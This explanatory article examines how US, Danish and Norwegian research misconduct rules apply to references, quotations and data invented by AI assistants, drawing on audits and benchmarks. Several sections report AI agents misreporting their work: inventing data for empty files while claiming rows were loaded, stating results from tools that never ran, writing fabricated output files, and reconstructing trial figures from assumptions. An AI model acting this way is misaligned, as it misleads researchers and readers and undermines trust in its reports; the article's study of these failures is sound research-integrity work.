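# Research misconduct rules that require intent, and fabrication by AI assistants

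## Misconduct rules and how AI assistants invent sources and data

Universities and research funders use research misconduct rules to decide whether a researcher has corrupted the scientific record, and what should happen if so. The rules deal mainly with fabrication (making things up), falsification (distorting real data or results) and plagiarism (taking others' work without credit). Most allow a finding only against someone who acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Officials wrote the rules for people, but many researchers now read and write with the help of AI assistants, which are programs built on large language models. An assistant can produce a reference, a quotation or a column of numbers that has no real source and that no person decided to invent.

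### What the rules are for and who applies them

US rules on research misconduct are based on the *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct* (2000), issued by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The policy covers federally funded research and applications for federal research funding. It is meant to protect the reliability of the research record, which includes laboratory notebooks, grant proposals, theses and talks as well as journal articles. Other rules cover harassment and misspent grant money, because these do not falsify the record.

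The researcher's own institution does most of the investigating because it is closest to the evidence and because the policy's drafters did not want to create a large federal bureaucracy to investigate every allegation. The funding agency then reviews the institution's record and decides whether to make its own federal finding. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) does this review for research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health.

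The current version of the health rule, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct*, has applied in full since January 2026 and sets out the stages of a misconduct case. An institution first assesses whether an allegation is credible and specific enough to pursue. It then holds an inquiry, normally of 90 days at most, to decide whether an investigation is warranted. It cannot yet find misconduct or rule on anyone's state of mind at this stage. The investigation includes recorded interviews and has a limit of 180 days unless ORI extends it. It ends in a report and a decision, which the institution sends to ORI. Other countries divide the work differently, and in Denmark a national board makes the decision.

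Under the 2000 policy, research misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism at any stage of research, from proposing a study and carrying it out to reporting the results or reviewing other people's work. Fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". The drafters added the word "data" after public comment to make clear that fabrication covers raw data as well as findings. The definition excludes honest error and differences of opinion, though an institution does not have to disprove them as a separate step.

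A finding requires proof of three things, and all three must be present:

- a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, which may be unwritten and may differ from field to field;
- a state of mind, in that the person acted "intentionally, or knowingly, or recklessly", any one of which is enough;
- a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not.

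Some commenters wanted a stricter standard of proof than preponderance of the evidence. The Office of Science and Technology Policy refused, reasoning that preponderance is the usual standard in civil fraud cases and that the public has even more at stake than the accused. A university may require stronger proof for its own discipline, but it must report to the agency under the federal standard.

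Agencies have since written the definition into their own regulations, at least one of which now mentions AI. The National Science Foundation's text, which Northern Kentucky University reproduces as it stood in December 2025, covers misconduct that an individual commits directly or through other persons or tools, including AI-based tools. A researcher can therefore commit fabrication by using a chatbot. That wording does not address what the researcher must have known about the chatbot's output.

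### Why a language model invents references

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers fit a language model to an enormous body of text until the probabilities it assigns to strings of words match those in the text. References follow a strong pattern of a few surnames, a title made from the field's usual terms, a journal, a year and some page numbers, and a model learns this pattern easily from many thousands of examples. Learning who published which title in which year is much harder, because no pattern predicts these facts and each one must appear in the training text, preferably many times. So when a user asks for a source on a narrow point, the model can produce a reference that has all the usual features but cites a work that doesn't exist.

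Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave this a mathematical form. They call a plausible falsehood a hallucination, and they compare generating statements with a simpler task, that of sorting plausible statements into valid and erroneous ones. For a pretrained model they prove, roughly, that

error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting.

The exact bound subtracts two terms. One is small when a question has many possible wrong answers. The other measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it low. When facts follow no pattern, the model should hallucinate at least as often as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A little-cited article is a similar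 kind of fact. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong, and none gave the correct year.

A second stage, post-training, is supposed to remove such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it fails because of how developers score their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 5 percent chance of naming the right source therefore gains 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". The researchers propose penalizing wrong answers. With a nine-point penalty, the same guess would lose about 8.5 points on average. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a related argument about training that rewards answers that look well supported.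 An invented citation looks as good as a real one unless the grader looks it up, which is too expensive for most training pipelines.

A model can invent quotations and data in the same way it invents references. Quotations have a recognisable style and tables of measurements have a recognisable format, so the model can produce either without a source document or data file.

AI models don't have to invent answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain, but few do so consistently. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. Of all responses, 55.4 percent named a paper that the researchers could not find in four bibliographic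 indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2 percent, but it declined about half the requests, and 21.3 percent of the answers it did give were inventions. The test was hard because 50 of the 69 passages had carried an invented reference in print and the prompt required full bibliographic details.

Results were better on an easier task. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers, again without search. The share of references that matched a real record rose from 78.3 percent at the low setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model uses before answering, to 84.8 percent at the high setting. The share with no acceptable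 match fell from 12.4 to 6.8 percent, and some of those may be real works that are missing from the databases.

Search helps because a model can copy real records instead of reconstructing them from memory. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), an experiment in which eleven models chose citations from a list of records, no model went outside the list in more than 1.2 percent of its citations, and five never did. Search of the open web is less reliable. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten search-connected systems gave as sources. Depending on the system, between 3 and 13 percent were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, the main archive of the web, so they had probably never existed. The systems dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may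 do better. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing each address and let them correct their own answers, dead links dropped below 1 percent.

Models still invent some references, for several reasons. When a search finds nothing, the scoring that Kalai and colleagues describe still favours a guess. A model can also garble a real record while copying it, so *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that connecting it to a database does not solve the problem by itself. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that models that three developers released in 2026 cite far more than their 2025 predecessors and, with search switched off, give more invented references per answer. This may be because training with search tools teaches models a habit of citing that persists when the tools are gone, but that is a conjecture.

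### How often invented references reach print

The best-known count of fabricated references is an audit that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published as a letter in *The Lancet* in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team took 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Of the papers' roughly 126 million references, 97.1 million had an identifier that the software could look up. The software compared each cited title with the record behind its identifier, filtered out likely false alarms, and searched four databases for the titles that still didn't match. A title found in none of them counted as fabricated.

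In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented reference. By 2025 the rate had risen to one in 458, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. It was 57 percent higher in review articles than in other papers. Of the affected papers, 91 percent contained only one or two invented references, but in one article on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were invented. At the time of the audit, publishers had acted on fewer than 2 percent of the affected papers.

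The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references...*, a statement from a co-author's employer, gives a total of 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and CIDRAP reports the same figure. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, apparently because two digits were swapped. Both numbers are probably far too low, because the audit skipped every reference without a usable identifier. The team estimated that 91 percent of the references it flagged really were fabricated, but Practical Neurology notes that it did not estimate how many it missed.

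A second audit used a different method and produced much larger numbers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references, also from about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central and from three servers for work that journals have not yet reviewed: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). Some real references fail to match because they are badly formatted or their source is obscure. The researchers therefore measured how often titles failed to match before language models came into use, and counted only the excess over that baseline. By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv to 1.91 percent on SSRN. Projecting to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references across the four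 collections in 2025.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8,140 invented references appeared in PubMed Central alone in August 2025, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in three years. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a working identifier, which invented references often lack, and this helps explain the gap. Both audits found invented references spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. Smaller hand-checked counts also show an increase. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of a large computing-education conference and 17 in those of 2026, some of them real titles with false authors.

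Neither audit can show what any author had in mind. Topaz's team lists paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and uncritical use of AI as possible causes, but could not tell which applied to a given paper. Some clusters looked like the product of a mill, such as 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of the papers with only one or two invented references were "likely honest mistakes" by people who had not checked what an AI tool gave them. That is a reasonable guess from the pattern, but nobody had asked the authors.

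The method of Zhao and colleagues estimates only the excess of unmatched references across a whole collection, so it cannot identify individual inventions. They found more unmatched references in fields where the wording of abstracts suggested heavier use of AI, and among authors with few earlier publications. This makes AI a likely cause of the general rise, an interpretation shared by Badalova and Mayr (2026) in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, but it does not prove that AI produced any particular reference. An institution with access to drafts, chat logs and the author would have to determine whether that author noticed invented references, suspected them or never checked.

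### Three cases and a missing culprit

Three hypothetical cases show what such an institution might face.

In the background case, a researcher has an AI assistant help with the introduction to a paper. Two of the works cited in the introduction do not exist. The paper's results do not depend on either.

In the review case, a researcher writes a literature review whose result is a tally of other people's studies. The researcher counts 100 studies, some of which an AI assistant supplied, and 5 of the 100 do not exist.

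In the data case, a researcher gives an assistant a data file and asks for an analysis. The assistant cannot open the file and makes up the numbers, which the researcher then reports.

Under the federal definition, fabrication means making something up and then recording or reporting it. A scientist who fills a notebook with measurements nobody took does both. In these cases, the AI assistant made something up and the researcher reported it. An institution can bring proceedings only against the researcher, who may have believed that every reference and number was real. These cases may therefore lack the intent to fabricate that the rule requires.

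## Fabrication: does an invented reference count as made-up data?

A researcher's state of mind matters only if what the assistant made up counts as "data or results". The numbers in the data case clearly do. A reference is harder to classify, because it normally points to somebody else's work and does not report the researcher's own findings. US misconduct rules do not define data, and officials and lawyers in the United States, Denmark and Norway have given different answers about much the same conduct.

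### Three kinds of faulty citation

*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) separates invented references from two other kinds of faulty citation. Its examples all involve Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

- **A reference with wrong details.** An author cites Kuhn's book for its argument that science sometimes advances by revolutions, but spells the name "Tomas" and dates the book 1963. The book exists and supports the claim.
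- **A real work misrepresented.** The reference is correct, but the author cites it for the claim that scientific progress depends on ethical standards. Kuhn's book makes no claims about professional ethics.
- **A work that does not exist.** An author cites a 1998 book by Kuhn called *The Ethics of Science and Technology in the 20th Century*. Kuhn never wrote it, though a reader from another field could easily believe in it.

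Resnik and Hosseini regard the first two as poor scholarship and only the last as possible misconduct, but they are not ranking the three by harm. A meta-analysis they cite found that almost 17 percent of quotations in medical publications were inaccurate, and that in roughly half of these the source did not support the claim at all. Misuse of a real paper may also be harder to catch than an invented reference, because anyone who searches for the paper will find it.

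When a reference mixes real and invented parts, it can be hard to tell whether it gives wrong details for a real work or cites one that does not exist. Norway's national commission on research misconduct faced this problem in March 2026, when it ruled on an appeal by a professor who had written two articles with a doctoral student. In Granskingsutvalget's *Uttalelse i klagesak*, the commission found that six works in the reference lists did not exist. For four of them, the authors could name a real article they had meant, and in two of those cases the text gave the right author and year. The commission still treated all six as fictitious because no reader could have traced them. It could not establish how the errors arose, and the student denied using AI.

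### How a reference can be data

Resnik and Hosseini used to think that an invented citation was irresponsible but never misconduct. They changed their minds, and their new argument has four steps:

1. Reporting made-up data or results is fabrication.
2. Data are the recorded facts that people need in order to validate a finding.
3. In review articles and in bibliometric studies, which look for patterns in the published literature, the references do that work.
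4. A researcher who reports invented references in such a study has therefore reported made-up data.

To argue that the fabrication is provable misconduct, they also claim that using an assistant's output without checking it is reckless.

The argument depends mostly on the definition of data. Resnik and Hosseini take theirs from a 1999 circular on federal grant conditions by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. It defines research data as recorded facts "commonly accepted in the scientific community as necessary to validate research findings". They also cite a 2019 European Union directive on open data, which has similar wording. Neither text is about misconduct, and the directive expressly excludes scientific publications from research data, which is awkward for an argument about citations. The argument still holds if the data are the entries in the researcher's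 own table of what each study reported, not the published studies themselves.

Their two examples fit that version well. In the first, a systematic review of a drug's side effects reports that 5 of 100 articles mention a particular reaction, but none of the 5 exists. Without them the count is 0 of 95. The second is a study of how the average number of authors per article has grown in some discipline. If 95 real articles average 4 authors and 5 invented ones list 10 each, the researcher will report an average of 4.3 instead of 4. Each invented article adds a made-up measurement, much like a false reading in a laboratory notebook.

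The resulting error can also be small. Suppose the 5 invented articles are among those that do not mention the side effect. The researcher then reports 5 percent (5 of 100) when the true figure is 5.3 percent (5 of 95). Even if the conclusion hardly changes, this still looks like fabrication on Resnik and Hosseini's definition, because a reader needs every counted article to validate the tally.

Resnik and Hosseini think references are rarely data outside reviews and bibliometrics. Authors use them to give credit, supply background, justify a method or support an interpretation. This is true no matter how many of the references are invented. Resnik and Hosseini mention a perspective piece in a medical journal in which 12 of the 14 references were hallucinated. A perspective piece offers opinions and usually has no findings to validate, so even that paper probably contains no fabrication in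 their sense.

The boundary is less firm than this suggests, because nearly every research paper opens with a short literature review. An author who writes that no trial has tested a drug in children, or that most earlier trials failed, is reporting a finding about the literature, with the references as evidence. Resnik and Hosseini would presumably call this background, but their definition of data does not obviously exclude it.

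They quickly rule out plagiarism and falsification. An invented reference cannot be plagiarism, because it gives credit, though for work that nobody did. In their view, it isn't falsification either, because falsification requires changing something that exists, and the assistant made the citation up. By the same reasoning, an assistant that garbles a real entry in a reviewer's table would raise a question of falsification, because it distorts a true record.

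The obvious objection is that this stretches the federal definition beyond what its drafters meant. Resnik and Hosseini concede that the idea is novel, "perhaps even radical", and that the drafters were probably not thinking of AI citations. They reply that scientific practice changes with technology, and that they are applying the rule's existing rationale to a new situation. This answers only part of the objection. The drafters could not have foreseen chatbots, but people could already invent references in 2000, so it was a fair question then whether "data" covered them. Resnik and Hosseini say they know of no reports of people doing so, which may be why nobody raised the question.

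The drafters' decision to add "data" to the definition gives them better support, since the studies in a review are its raw material.

A second objection is that allegations may overwhelm universities if invented references can be misconduct. Resnik and Hosseini answer that they are not calling for a search of past papers and that most cases fall outside their argument. But the reviews that remain are not negligible, because reviews were more likely than other papers to contain invented references in the *Lancet* audit.

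### What NIH and ORI have said

US health officials have moved from a broad statement to a narrow one in about a year. The University of Maine's *NIH Notice* reproduces a July 2025 warning from the National Institutes of Health to grant applicants that using AI could lead to "plagiarism, fabricated citations, or other kinds of research misconduct". The wording implies that a fabricated citation is a kind of misconduct, but NIH did not explain why and did not mention data.

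On May 14, 2026, staff of NIH and ORI posted a list of situations that might raise misconduct concerns. One was presenting non-existent, AI-generated references "overtly as real", which "could constitute data fabrication". The staff linked to Resnik and Hosseini's paper but left out its main condition, that the references must function as data. Someone who read only the post could conclude that two false references in an introduction might be fabrication, which they are not under that condition. The staff may have meant "overtly" to limit the example to deliberate deception, but they did not explain the word.

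ORI released formal guidance on generative AI on August 14, 2026, for institutions that are handling misconduct proceedings. According to the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, ORI's view is that an invented reference in a grant application or an article may not count as fabricated data under the health rule. But where references are themselves data, as in a literature review, they can be the subject of a misconduct allegation. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, from the consulting firm Ankura, also says that fabrication concerns data or results, and that a reference that is neither may fall outside it.

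ORI has essentially adopted Resnik and Hosseini's distinction. A committee looking at research funded by the Public Health Service should give the guidance more weight than the May post, because it is later, more specific, and issued by the office that will review the committee's work. Its wording is still cautious about both cases, since a reference in an ordinary paper "may not" be data and one in a review "can" lead to an allegation. It also creates no new rule and does not apply to research funded by other agencies.

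Under the narrow reading, few invented references would count as fabrication in grant applications, the documents NIH was worried about in 2025. An application proposes future research, so apart from preliminary results it contains few findings for its references to validate. The federal definition covers fabrication "in proposing" research, but only if the applicant made up data or results. NIH has other ways to respond, and Arizona and Ankura point out that conduct outside the definition of misconduct can still break a funder's or journal's rules.

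### The Danish dispute over one word

Danish law defines fabrication as the undisclosed construction of data, or substitution with fictitious data. This definition comes from Folketingstidende's *Forslag til Lov om videnskabelig uredelighed m.v* (2017), the bill behind the current Research Misconduct Act. Its drafters modelled their definitions on the American ones, according to remarks reproduced in Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's *Afgørelse* (2024), a plagiarism ruling by the national board that decides Danish misconduct cases. But they left out the American words "or results". If the Danish act also prohibits making up results, "data" must mean more than raw measurements.

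Whether an invented reference counts as made-up data is disputed. Denmark's research misconduct board, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, ruled on AI-invented references twice in 2025. It found misconduct by Hans Bonde, a former University of Copenhagen professor, but not by a group of grant applicants. The board's annual report, *Årsberetning 2025* (2026), summarizes both decisions. In each, the board held that creating and using fictitious references without disclosing it is fabrication. In Bonde's case it added that "data" has a broad meaning. It did not ask whether anyone needed the references to validate a finding.

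This definition is broad enough to cover trivial inventions, but the act excludes fabrication that had only minor importance for the research. The drafters intended this exclusion for small, entirely peripheral fabrications with no effect on the work. Bonde's invented passages and references were all in the introduction to a manuscript. The board decided that they were not entirely peripheral, given their number, their character and the influence of an introduction on research design.

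Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, disagrees on both points in an opinion he wrote unpaid at Bonde's request. *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling* (University Post, 2026) describes his argument. Nielsen says that data generally means the material being studied, such as measurements or historical sources, and that the references in Bonde's introduction were supplementary literature that affected neither the analysis nor the conclusions. The manuscript was an English adaptation of an article Bonde had already published in Danish, so it is hard to see how its introduction could have influenced the design of the research. Bonde's lawyer has used the opinion to ask the board to reopen the case.

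Thomas Riis, another law professor at Copenhagen and a former chair of its committee on questionable research practices, replied in University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*. According to Riis, the act's preparatory works, the official explanations that accompanied the bill, state that "data" should be read broadly to include all instances of undisclosed construction. Riis therefore finds it difficult to see why the term should exclude fictitious sources. Morten Rosenmeier, of the same faculty, would not comment on Bonde's case but agrees that fictitious information can be fabricated data, whether a person or a machine produced it.

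Riis has the better argument about the meaning of "data", if the preparatory works are as clear as Riis reports. The structure of the act also supports Riis, since drafters who exclude peripheral fabrications can use a broad definition without covering them. Nielsen can answer that the definition follows an American model, and that ORI, the American office responsible for health research, now reads its own text more narrowly. But ORI published that reading nine years after the Danish bill, so it is weak evidence of what the Danish drafters intended. Nielsen's point about importance is stronger. If the references changed nothing in the research, the exclusion for minor cases could help Bonde even under the board's broad definition.

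The Norwegian commission took an intermediate position. It started from a broader definition than the American or Danish text, because the preparatory works to Norway's law describe fabrication as constructing data, descriptions, information or results, and national ethics guidelines mention false sources. But it held that an introduction's account of existing knowledge is not research data as such, and that fictitious references there lie at the outer edge of fabrication. They clearly become fabrication if the claims they support have no basis in real literature, or if they misrepresent the field.

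To decide whether the six references were fabrication or carelessness, the commission looked at the authors' corrections. The authors supplied real sources for four and deleted two, and only one word of the text had to change. The commission concluded that the errors were closer to carelessness than to fabrication, and overturned the misconduct finding by the professor's institution.

A practical weakness of this test is that an author who relied on an assistant can look for a real paper after the accusation. They will often find one, because an assistant's claims about a familiar topic tend to be conventional. Finding one shows that the literature supports the sentence, but not that the author knew this when writing it.

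### How the cases come out

The table below applies each reading to the background case, the review case and a third case, an invented quotation. In the third case, a researcher asks an assistant for a passage from a real book and prints the words it supplies, but the book does not contain them. The table leaves state of mind aside and assumes that the researcher disclosed nothing.

| Reading of the rule | Background case | Review case | Invented quotation |
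|---|---|---|---|
| Resnik and Hosseini: data are what validates findings | Not fabrication | Fabrication | Fabrication if a finding rests on it |
| ORI's guidance: references count only where they are the data | Probably not fabrication | Can be fabrication | Open, but likely to depend on whether the quotation is data |
| Danish board: data has a broad meaning | Fabrication, but excluded if of minor importance | Fabrication, with the same exclusion | Fabrication, with the same exclusion |
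| Nielsen: data are the object of research | Not fabrication | Fabrication | Fabrication if the book is what the researcher is studying |
| Norwegian commission: the claims need real support | Depends on whether real works support the text | Fabrication if the result is distorted | Likely fabrication if the quotation matters to the argument |

In the background case, the two references are not data on either the American readings or Nielsen's, though the reasons differ slightly. Resnik and Hosseini would say that the results can be validated without them, and Nielsen would add that they are not what the researcher was studying. The Danish board would accept both statements and still call the references fabricated. The case would then depend on the exclusion for minor importance, and two references that do not affect the results have a stronger claim to it than Bonde's ten passages did.

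In the review case, there is little dispute over whether the invented studies count as data. The published studies are the object of the research, so even Nielsen's definition covers them, and the tally cannot be validated if some of them do not exist. A Danish researcher could still argue that the fabrication was of minor importance if removing the 5 invented studies moves the result only from 5 to 5.3 percent. The US definition has no exclusion for minor importance, although a finding of misconduct still requires a significant departure from accepted practice. So Denmark, despite its broader definition of data, might excuse a small distortion that the US rule would cover.

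The invented quotation does not fit any of Resnik and Hosseini's three kinds of faulty citation, which they do not present as a complete list. The book is real, the reference may be correct, and the researcher has not misread the book, since the words were never in it. On their definition of data, whether the words count depends on how the researcher uses them. A historian who bases an interpretation of a politician on a sentence from the politician's diary needs that sentence to validate the finding, and if an assistant invented it, the historian has reported made-up data. The same is true of an interview study that prints words no participant spoke. A decorative quotation at the head of an introduction is not data, because it does not validate a finding.

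Nielsen's definition gives the same result for the diary, because Nielsen lists historical sources as examples of data. It differs from Resnik and Hosseini's when a finding depends on a quotation from another scholar whose work the researcher is using but not studying. Resnik and Hosseini could count that quotation as data, but Nielsen probably could not. The Danish board would readily count all of these as fabrication, since it treated the invented passages in Bonde's introduction as fabricated along with the references. In Norway, the author would have trouble repairing the text as the professor and student did. A real article can replace an invented one as support for a general claim, but if the politician never wrote the sentence, no correct reference exists for it.

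An assistant may also alter a genuine quotation, for example by dropping a "not" or joining two sentences from different pages. If the quotation counts as data, the researcher has reported a changed record, and the charge would be falsification.

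## Invented data, results and records

The US, Danish and Norwegian misconduct rules all cover invented data, including made-up measurements and interview answers. The dispute is about what the researcher knew and what they told readers about where the material came from.

### Synthetic data

Researchers often make up data for good reasons. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. The field has no agreed definition, but *Synthetic Health Data* describes datasets that are informative about the real world while containing few or no actual measurements. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, said in an interview for Environmental Factor's *Synthetic data created by generative AI poses ethical challenges* (2025) that scientists have used synthetic data for more than 60 years, for example to try out a hypothesis before paying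 for a field study.

Some uses of artificial records do not rely on them as evidence about real patients. *Leveraging Synthetic Data to Facilitate Research* describes how outside researchers write their code using an imitation of England's cancer registry. Analysts with access to the real records then run the code on them. *Innovative digital twin framework for early risk detection and personalized perinatal healthcare* describes a pregnancy-monitoring system whose developers tested their software on 500 artificial patients and stated that the records were not evidence of clinical validity.

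Other researchers draw medical conclusions from synthetic records. *Association Between Human Papillomavirus Vaccination and the Risk of Cervical Cancer*, an Israeli study, analysed a synthetic version of a health insurer's database. As its methods section states, software built this version from real patients' records to preserve their statistical relationships. A chatbot that has never had access to the records can't do this, so the blood pressures it makes up carry no information about any particular group of patients.

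The same artificial numbers can therefore be legitimate in one paper and fabricated in another, depending on how the author describes them. In their May 2026 post, NIH and ORI staff listed "generating data with AI and claiming it was obtained another way" as possible fabrication or falsification. The Danish definition covers this explicitly with the word "undisclosed". The American definition has no disclosure condition, so read literally it would cover an openly labelled simulation. Presumably the simulation's author is protected because misconduct also requires a significant departure from accepted practice.

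Resnik and his co-authors warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2025) about both accidental and deliberate misuse of AI-generated synthetic data. Accidental misuse happens when someone mistakes a synthetic dataset for a real one. Resnik suggests watermarks but doubts they would be enough, since scientists still cite retracted papers that journals have clearly marked. Watermarking also requires someone who knows the data are synthetic, and there may be no such person when an assistant invents numbers in the middle of an analysis.

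### Analysis agents that fill in missing data

Many researchers now give data to an agent, a language model that can open files, run code and write up the result. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested what agents do when a task cannot be completed honestly. It gave seven models 33 research tasks, each with a hidden obstacle, for a total of 231 runs. The only correct response was to report the obstacle and stop. Human annotators judged 15.6 percent of the runs to be outright misconduct and found some problem in 34.2 percent.

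The three tasks with missing data come closest to the data case. All seven models generated artificial data in all three, and differed only in whether they disclosed it. In one task the data file had nine column headings and no rows. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received the fewest misconduct verdicts overall, reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It then gave average vibration and temperature readings for four machines that did not exist and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

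When Yang and colleagues removed the wording that pressed the agent to complete the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6 to 3.2 percent, but the models generated artificial data as often as before. A researcher who writes "give me a full report, no excuses" may therefore make the agent less likely to warn that it invented data, even without asking for anything false. The tasks were deliberately impossible, so the percentages do not show how often agents invent data in ordinary research.

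In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made one step fail in a controlled way. The agents could usually still complete the task by another route. Across 2,100 runs, they recovered and gave the right answer in 45.6 percent, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1 percent, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3 percent. The last figure ranged from 5.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9 percent for the smallest model. None of the four was among the strongest models of late 2026.

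The type of failure mattered more than the model. When the system refused access to a file, the agents admitted failure in 78.1 percent of runs and gave a confident wrong answer in 15.3 percent. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error message, confident wrong answers rose to 38.3 percent. The agents rarely asked for the data again. In one run, the agent received half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

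Kaynar and colleagues call that fabrication, but a misconduct committee probably should not, because the agent added up real rows and made up none. If a researcher published the figure, the committee would have to decide whether leaving out half the data was falsification or an error. The results on refused access are more relevant to the data case, in which the assistant could not open the file. They suggest that an assistant in that situation may well invent numbers but will more often report the problem.

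Software checks can catch some of this. Kaynar and colleagues added a second model to supervise the agent, and code that compared the figures in the final answer with what the tools had returned. Confident wrong answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes an Earth-science system whose agents had filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers when a download failed. A program now scans the agents' code for this pattern and stops the run if it finds it, and a tool that cannot reach its source must report a failure.

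### Runs that never happened

An agent can also report the result of a calculation or search it never did. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which one of 13 models gave a wrong answer, and counted those in which the agent stated results from a tool that had not run. The share was zero for two models and 42.5 percent for the worst.

The software around the models was much of the cause. In nearly all such runs by the commercial models, the model wrote its request to use a tool and its final answer in the same stretch of text. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained whatever result the model predicted. One model called its tools in 61 percent of runs with this software and 93.5 percent with a different interface. To judge whether an assistant could have invented a result, an investigator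 therefore needs to know which program the researcher used as well as which model.

Agents sometimes start a task and then fabricate the results. *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce published physics papers, describes agents that wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors and then produced output files in the required format with invented contents. In one quantum-physics task the numbers were wrong by orders of magnitude. An expert would notice the error, but the file would pass a check that it exists and has the right columns.

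The highest published figure comes from MLR-Bench, a 2025 test of agents on machine-learning research. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that MLR-Bench found fabricated or invalid results in about 80 percent of the cases inspected. An invalid result may come from a real but badly designed experiment, so the figure is not a rate of invention. *Beyond fabrication* also notes that such evidence rests mostly on expert review or a single AI judge, and that nobody has checked these verdicts claim by claim against blinded human labels.

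### Extraction, transcripts and images

In a meta-analysis, researchers pool results from many published trials into one estimate. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an evaluation on 100 research tasks, describes an agent that could not read one trial's results because the tables were images. The tool it used to fetch the page replied that it could not fabricate or estimate the numbers. The agent then did so itself, assuming that untreated animals gained about 2,800 grams and working out values for the other groups from scraps of text. It reported a statistically significant harmful effect at one dose (p = 0.047).

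*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* treats this as a borderline case of a rare type of failure. The agent used real figures for some groups and called the step a "reconstruction" in its code. Meta-analysts legitimately reconstruct missing statistics, for instance by calculating a standard deviation from a published confidence interval. But they start from a number the trial reported, whereas the agent started from an assumption. A researcher who published the agent's pooled effect as the trials' own evidence would be reporting made-up results, and could discover this only by reading the code or checking the trial.

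Interview research has a similar problem. *Open Science at the generative AI turn* cites a study in which generative AI, asked to analyse a dataset, invented quotations and data. A researcher can catch an invented quotation by searching the transcript for it. But if transcription software added a sentence nobody spoke, the search will find it, and the researcher can only catch the error by checking the recording. This may be why the University of Arizona expects researchers to disclose AI transcription of interviews and focus groups, but makes disclosure optional for meetings and notes that are not research data.

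Image software can change data without inventing a whole record. A phone camera may automatically sharpen a photograph or reduce its noise, which can strengthen or remove a faint mark the researcher is trying to measure. The researcher may never see the unaltered picture. The charge in such a case would be falsification, because the image comes from a real observation.

### ORI's guidance on AI-made and AI-altered data

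ORI addressed these situations in its August 2026 guidance on generative AI. According to the University of Arizona's summary, if researchers generate or process data with AI tools and fail to disclose this, or describe it inaccurately, that can count as evidence of fabrication or falsification. A committee could therefore consider a researcher's undisclosed use of an assistant to clean a real dataset as evidence of misconduct, even if the cleaning was sound.

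ORI does not treat disclosure as a complete defence. A disclosed use that departs from accepted practice in the field may still be evidence of misconduct. If the methods section disclosed only that the author used an AI tool for data analysis, readers would not know that the tool had supplied the data.

ORI also considers tools that alter data automatically, such as smartphone cameras. If a generative AI tool alters research data, the researcher has the burden of proving honest error. But the institution or the health department must still prove misconduct, as Ankura notes, including that the researcher acted at least recklessly.

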